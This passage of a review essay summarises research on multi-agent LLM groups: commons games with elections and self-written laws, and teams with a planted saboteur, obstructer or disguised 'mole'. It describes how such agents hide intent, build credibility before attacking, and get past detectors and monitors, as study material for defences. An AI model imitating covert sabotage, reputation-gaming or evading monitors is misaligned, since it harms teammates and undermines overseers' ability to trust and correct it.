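A free rider in this game can avoid punishment by joining the group without sanctions, but then it no longer benefits from the other group's contributions. Fishers who opted out of sanctions, however, would still be using the same lake as everyone else.

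### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of GovSim in which agents elected a leader before each harvest. Four of the eight agents were candidates, with attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive. Each proposed a plan, and the candidate with the most votes led the group. The leader saw everyone's catch and reported on it, but could lie. Each agent still decided privately how much to take.

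Across three models, groups with elections lasted 129 percent longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55 percent more. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when the prompts encouraged honesty:

| Leadership | Runs that lasted all six cycles | Total harvest | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 118 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 63% | 179 | 0.79 |
| Always the same leader, prosocial | 90% | 221 | 0.97 |
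| Always the same leader, competitive | 0% | 101 | 0.78 |

A good permanent leader did better than elections, but a bad one was disastrous. Elections helped mainly by keeping bad candidates out of office, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

Competitive candidates overfished even when they lost elections. In evenly mixed groups, they took 11.5 units per cycle on average, when about 6.25 would have been sustainable. Altruistic and prosocial candidates took less than 5, so the group's survival depended partly on their restraint. The leaderless groups used for comparison contained only neutral agents, so some of the benefit may have come from adding altruistic members rather than from the elections.

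Adding a lead agent also raised scores when agents shared a token budget. But those agents could stop jobs that were wasting the budget, while Faulkner's leaders could only persuade.

### Laws that agents write themselves

A law can restrain an agent even when persuasion would not. In Rehm's experiment with hungry fishers, some groups could write laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each proposal on a copy of the simulation, the agents voted, and the simulation automatically applied every approved law. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

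When the lake could feed everyone, self-government raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When supply only just covered the group's needs, the share was 5 percent with or without laws.

In the harshest condition, the lake eventually supplied 28 tons a round, enough for four of the five agents. Laws raised the success rate only from 0 to 2.5 percent. Expelling one member early would have balanced supply and demand, but agents kept voting such laws down. Across all conditions, proposals to expel specific members passed 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.4 percent for catch limits. In the harshest condition, 91 of 118 such proposals were also excessive, since they would have expelled at least two members at once.

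Support for a law depended strongly on how the ballot presented it. Rehm tested one law, changing only when its expulsion would take effect. The law won 8 percent of votes when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no effect. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

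Starting the group with a shared fund of 100 tons raised the success rate in the harshest condition to 27.5 percent, mostly without expelling anyone. Letting the models reason for longer raised it just as much, but all of those successful groups expelled members. Giving one agent the power to pass laws on its own raised the success rate to 15 percent, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

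These groups failed because they could not agree on adequate laws in time. No agent could exceed a catch limit once it was law, so compliance was not a problem.

### How the remedies compare with Ostrom's conditions

The experiments with AI agents reproduce only some of the features that Ostrom found in long-lived commons. Danassis and colleagues compare their fishers' turn-taking to rules about who may harvest and when, but the fishers could not monitor one another. Faulkner's groups had a monitor whom voters could replace, but no binding limits. Rehm's groups could make binding rules, and the simulation detected every violation without using any of the groups' resources.

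None of these experiments isolates the effect of penalties that rise with repeated offences, another of those features. In the game with sanctions, agents got new identifiers each round, so nobody could recognise a repeat offender. Rehm's agents could have written rising penalties into law. Support for expelling another agent, the most severe penalty, fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that expulsion required a documented violation and a prior warning.

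Making their own rules seems to help AI agents when the resource is plentiful, as it did in Ostrom's laboratory groups. But it did little for Rehm's groups when there was no longer enough to feed everyone, even if they all held back.

### Who could impose any of this

Many of these remedies assume a designer who controls every agent. Inequity aversion, D3C and learned group rewards change how agents train, and a universalization prompt has to be in each agent's instructions. Radke and colleagues warn that it may not be possible to have agents that care only about the group when different manufacturers build them. Tewolde and colleagues object that training or prompting agents to behave well depends on the willingness of users and model providers. An owner may well gain if their agent stays selfish while the others share.

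Their own alternative does not require agents to be unselfish, but most of it still requires authority. A contract works only if someone can collect the payment, and players must trust a mediator to follow its plan for it to be of any use. Whoever runs the resource could hold that authority. The operator of a shared server can enforce a quota without knowing how any agent was trained, if it can tell the users apart. The code-hosting sites that crawlers flooded had great difficulty doing so.

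Repeated play needs no authority, as long as the players recognise each other and expect to meet again. It is the hardest arrangement to extend to a large commons, because agents that punish a cheat by taking more of the resource also hurt everyone else.

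## Whether teams notice a harmful member and recover

A team has to identify a harmful member before it can correct or exclude that member. In Huang and colleagues' programming teams, added checkers recovered most of the performance lost to a faulty agent, but those agents could inspect each message before acting on it. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested teams that had to keep working while they talked.

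### A kitchen with one bad cook

Four agents running GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to serve as many onion and tomato soups as possible. Two fetched ingredients, the third sliced them and filled the pots, and the fourth cooked and served. In three quarters of the games, the agent that fetched tomatoes had hidden instructions to misbehave in one of three ways:

- **Breaking its word:** it agreed to a job in the chat and then did a different one.
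- **Taking over jobs:** it did its own job but also kept occupying its teammates' stations.
- **Disrupting the flow:** it left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, so that teammates had to go and get them.

Each kind of agent misbehaved in about 30 percent of the relevant steps. Heo and colleagues ran 30 games for every combination of three kitchens, four kinds of team and two levels of monitoring, or 720 in all. The table shows averages over the three kitchens with ordinary monitoring:

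| Team | Soups served | Step at which a teammate first noticed (of 250) | Games in which teammates named the member | Games in which one message named it and described the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| One member breaks its word | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| One member takes over jobs | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| One member disrupts the flow | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

Teammates can spot a broken promise by comparing a message with the sender's next action. Disruption, such as misplacing a tomato, is harder to spot because it causes trouble only later, when a slice is missing. When Heo and colleagues used Gemini and Qwen models, disruption again did the most damage and took the longest to notice.

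The naming rates probably overstate how well the teams understood the problem. The instructions required agents to address a teammate by name whenever they raised a problem, and everyone depended on the tomato deliveries. In 64 of the 90 games with a disruptor, teammates repeated the same request without adding new information.

### Why naming the member is not enough

Nothing the teammates wrote could change the harmful agent's actions, so the team could recover only by working around it. Teams with a promise-breaker clearly improved after noticing the problem, while teams with a disruptor showed no clear recovery.

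Heo and colleagues attribute this to what the messages contained. Agents who read that the right-hand pot holds only tomatoes know what to do next. In games with a promise-breaker, the speaker changed its own plan in 48 percent of corrective messages, often by taking over the neglected job. Teammates of a disruptor could see that a slice was missing, but they rarely worked out that someone had left it on a distant table.

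Games with a promise-breaker averaged 6.4 soups when at least one message both named the member and described the fault. The published averages imply just under 5 soups when teammates only named it. With a disruptor, the difference was smaller (5.0 versus about 4.6). The messages may not have caused these differences, because a team that understands its kitchen better will probably both write better messages and cook more soup.

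Agents can also identify a harmful member but fail to use that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four votes, and one party, the obstructer, secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the parties rated how much they trusted one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, honest parties gave the obstructer their lowest rating in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments.

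Ratings alone did not significantly increase agreement. In a setting with one hard bargainer among the honest parties, Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached a deal 45.5 percent of the time without ratings and 35.5 to 45 percent with them, depending on the rating method. When Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same ratings with instructions on how to use them, agreement rose to between 61.5 and 66 percent. The instructions worked well only with informative ratings, since agreement was only 49 percent when every party had the same fixed rating.

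A deal could pass without the obstructer only if all four honest parties accepted it, so one honest party holding out for better terms could block it. Some agents reasoned that a deal was already lost because the obstructer would reject it, although the deal didn't need the obstructer's vote.

With two hard bargainers, the instructions raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. The instructions also did not clearly help Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, even though these agents rated the others more accurately than Grok agents did.

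### What suspicion costs

Heo and colleagues also tested stronger monitoring. When progress fell short, agents now had to name the responsible teammate, describe the problem and tell that teammate what to do. The table shows the average number of soups:

| Team | Ordinary monitoring | Strong monitoring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| One member breaks its word | 6.7 | 6.5 | −0.2 |
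| One member takes over jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| One member disrupts the flow | 2.7 | 4.8 | +2.1 |

Strong monitoring helped most against the disruptor, but it cut the output of healthy teams by 37.5 percent. Their members mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure. Each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused, though the delay would usually have ended on its own.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many teams have a harmful member. If a fraction *p* of teams have a disruptor and the rest are healthy, strong monitoring changes the average output by

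2.1*p* − 3.0(1 − *p*).

Strong monitoring raises average output only if *p*, the share of teams with a disruptor, is above 3.0/5.1, or 59 percent. If one team in ten has a disruptor, strong monitoring lowers average output from about 7.5 soups to 5.0. For members that take over jobs, the threshold is 67 percent, and for promise-breakers strong monitoring doesn't raise average output at any value of *p*.

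Even these break-even points may be too low. The scores for ordinary monitoring differ from those in the first table, although both describe the same condition. If the first table is right, strong monitoring gains only 0.1 soups against a disruptor, and the break-even point rises to 96 percent.

A team could instead switch to strong monitoring only after an automatic check finds a warning sign. The check could track how many ingredients reach the pots, which would not interrupt anyone. Suppose one team in ten has a disruptor, and the check flags 80 percent of those teams. Based on the second table's figures, strong monitoring of flagged teams would do more good than harm overall if the check wrongly flags fewer than about 6 percent of healthy teams.

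Strong monitoring is easier to justify if a harmful member can do much more damage. If it prevented a loss worth 300 soups, it would be worthwhile even with a harmful member in only 1 percent of teams.

Other kinds of monitoring also have drawbacks. In *ORBIT* (2026), a monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 percent of harmless programming tasks, but the agents found other ways to complete all of them. A stricter defence used a second model to summarise the results of tools before the main model saw them. It reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 agents from about 3 percent to none, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 90.5 to 80.8 percent. If one task in ten came under attack, a successful attack would have to do about 30 times as much harm as a failed task to justify that defence.

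### Weighting members by their record

A system can also limit a bad member's influence by giving each answer a weight based on its author's record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with a credibility of 0.5 and update it after each question:

1. A judge outside the team gives the team's answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1.
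2. The judge also estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer, *c*.
3. The system multiplies each agent's credibility by 1 + *ηcr*, where *η* sets the speed of learning.

If *ηc* is 0.1, an answer with a reward of −1 lowers an agent's credibility from 0.5 to 0.45. An agent whose objection the team ignored contributed little to the bad answer, so it loses little credibility.

These weights can let honest agents prevail when most members are bad. If two honest agents each have a credibility of 0.8 and three saboteurs each have 0.3, the honest agents have a combined weight of 1.6 and the saboteurs 0.9. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams with this makeup, in which the saboteurs inserted subtle errors. On school mathematics problems, credibility scores raised accuracy from 23 to 43 percent in a team of Llama 3.2 agents and from 65 to 75.5 percent in a team of Qwen2.5 agents.

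With the scores, accuracy on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics stayed near 31 percent whether one or four of the five members were saboteurs. Simpler methods never exceeded 24 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the scores made these weak teams steadier but left them only about 6 points above chance.

The method depends heavily on the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o mini, which was stronger than the agents. When they used the small Llama model instead, the Qwen team's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54 percent. They acknowledge that if a task needs a very capable judge, it may be better to let that judge do the task. Even with GPT-4o mini as the judge, majority voting did better than the method on school mathematics. The judge sometimes misjudged contributions, and saboteurs sometimes switched to the right answer after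 discussion.

### Earning trust before an attack

An agent can also build a good record to use in a later attack. When *ηc* is 0.1, eight good answers can raise an agent's credibility from 0.5 to the maximum of 1. Its credibility then stays at or above 0.5 until its seventh bad answer. During that time, its answers carry more weight than a newcomer's. Several such agents could outvote a larger honest group whose members have weaker records.

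*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks each new answer before relying on the record of the agent that gave it. The check combines three signals: how closely the answer agrees with the others, a small model's estimate of whether it is correct, and signs of manipulation. *MiniRep* also limits the combined weight of agents that run the same model, because several copies repeating one mistake are not independent evidence.

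Using this method, teams of ten with three malicious members answered 62 percent of competition mathematics problems correctly, compared with 54.4 percent for the best existing method. The lead was almost as large without an attack, at 66.8 to 59.3 percent. Checking current answers therefore seems to have improved the choice of answers in general, without making the system much more resistant to attack.

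Zhang and colleagues also tested their method against attackers that first built up a reputation, using eight versions of a programming test. It beat the best existing method in five versions, tied in two and lost in one, but it won by only one to three problems out of 100. *DynaTrust* (2026) also keeps revising trust as members act, and had fewer false alarms than earlier defences against agents that turn harmful after behaving well.

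### Members that hide their intent

A harmful member may never give an obviously wrong answer. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, placed one such agent in teams running GPT-4o mini and tested four ways for it to hide its intent. In teams of equals without a leader, 84 percent of programming problems had correct solutions when nobody was malicious. The table shows what happened with each strategy, and how well a detector called AgentXposed found the agent in separate tests on general-knowledge questions:

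| What the harmful member did | Programming problems solved | Harmful members flagged | Flagged members that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a plausible but inferior solution | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Shifted the team to a different question | 51% | 66% | 78% |
| Presented false information as accepted fact | 55% | 68% | 78% |
| Caused delay through needless analysis | 77% | 56% | 76% |

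The delaying agent did relatively little harm to accuracy but increased the team's token use by 45 percent. It was also the hardest to detect, because careful colleagues also raise extra concerns.

AgentXposed has a language model score each agent on six personality traits, including honesty, based on its messages. It then looks for changes in these scores and asks follow-up questions adapted from a police interrogation method. It worked much better against agents that didn't try to hide. In teams with a coordinator, a combined measure of the last two columns was above 89 for undisguised attacks and between 67 and 78 for disguised ones.

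Every team in these tests had a harmful member, and the detector's flags would be less reliable if harmful members were rarer. If they were ten times rarer relative to honest ones and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 24 percent of the agents it flagged for causing delay would be harmful, instead of 76 percent.

False alarms are especially harmful if the team expels everyone the detector flags. Even removing a harmful agent did not always help. When Xie and colleagues removed agents that argued for inferior solutions, accuracy rose by around 10 percentage points in several knowledge and arithmetic tests but fell on programming in all three team structures, possibly because the team lost a worker. Reminding the flagged agent of its role and task, instead of removing it, raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A more determined attacker might ignore such reminders.

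### When the lone dissenter is right

Teams also fail when they ignore a member who disagrees with everyone else and is right. In Anthropic's test of groups whose members each held a different decisive fact, all models except Mythos 5 did worse than a coin toss. To succeed, an agent had to recognise that its fact mattered and argue for it, and the others had to give that fact more weight than what they all already knew. The scores do not show which of these two steps failed.

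The suspicion that helps against a lying scout would do harm here, so Anthropic points to human institutions, which make trust depend on circumstances. For example, courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness.

Weighting answers by agreement could make it even harder for a lone dissenter to prevail. In Zhang and colleagues' method, an agent that alone has the decisive fact would lose weight for disagreeing. Ebrahimi and colleagues' judge could reward that agent, but only if the judge identified the right answer.

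Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams make poor use of an expert even when they know who it is. Teams of four would have scored 47.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, if they had always followed a member with the right answer when there was one. After four rounds of discussion, they scored 28 percent, or 36 percent if they knew which member had the most expertise on each question.

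In another task, teams ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a crash on the moon. Members often proposed a rank between the expert's and everyone else's, and teams that compromised more did worse. If the expert correctly ranks an item first and the other three members rank it ninth, an equal average puts it seventh, which corrects only a quarter of their error.

The same tendency to compromise limits a saboteur's influence. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. Compromise offers less protection against a member that changes the question. When Xie and colleagues expanded a team with one such member from three agents to six, the team's accuracy on programming problems fell from 56 to 31 percent.
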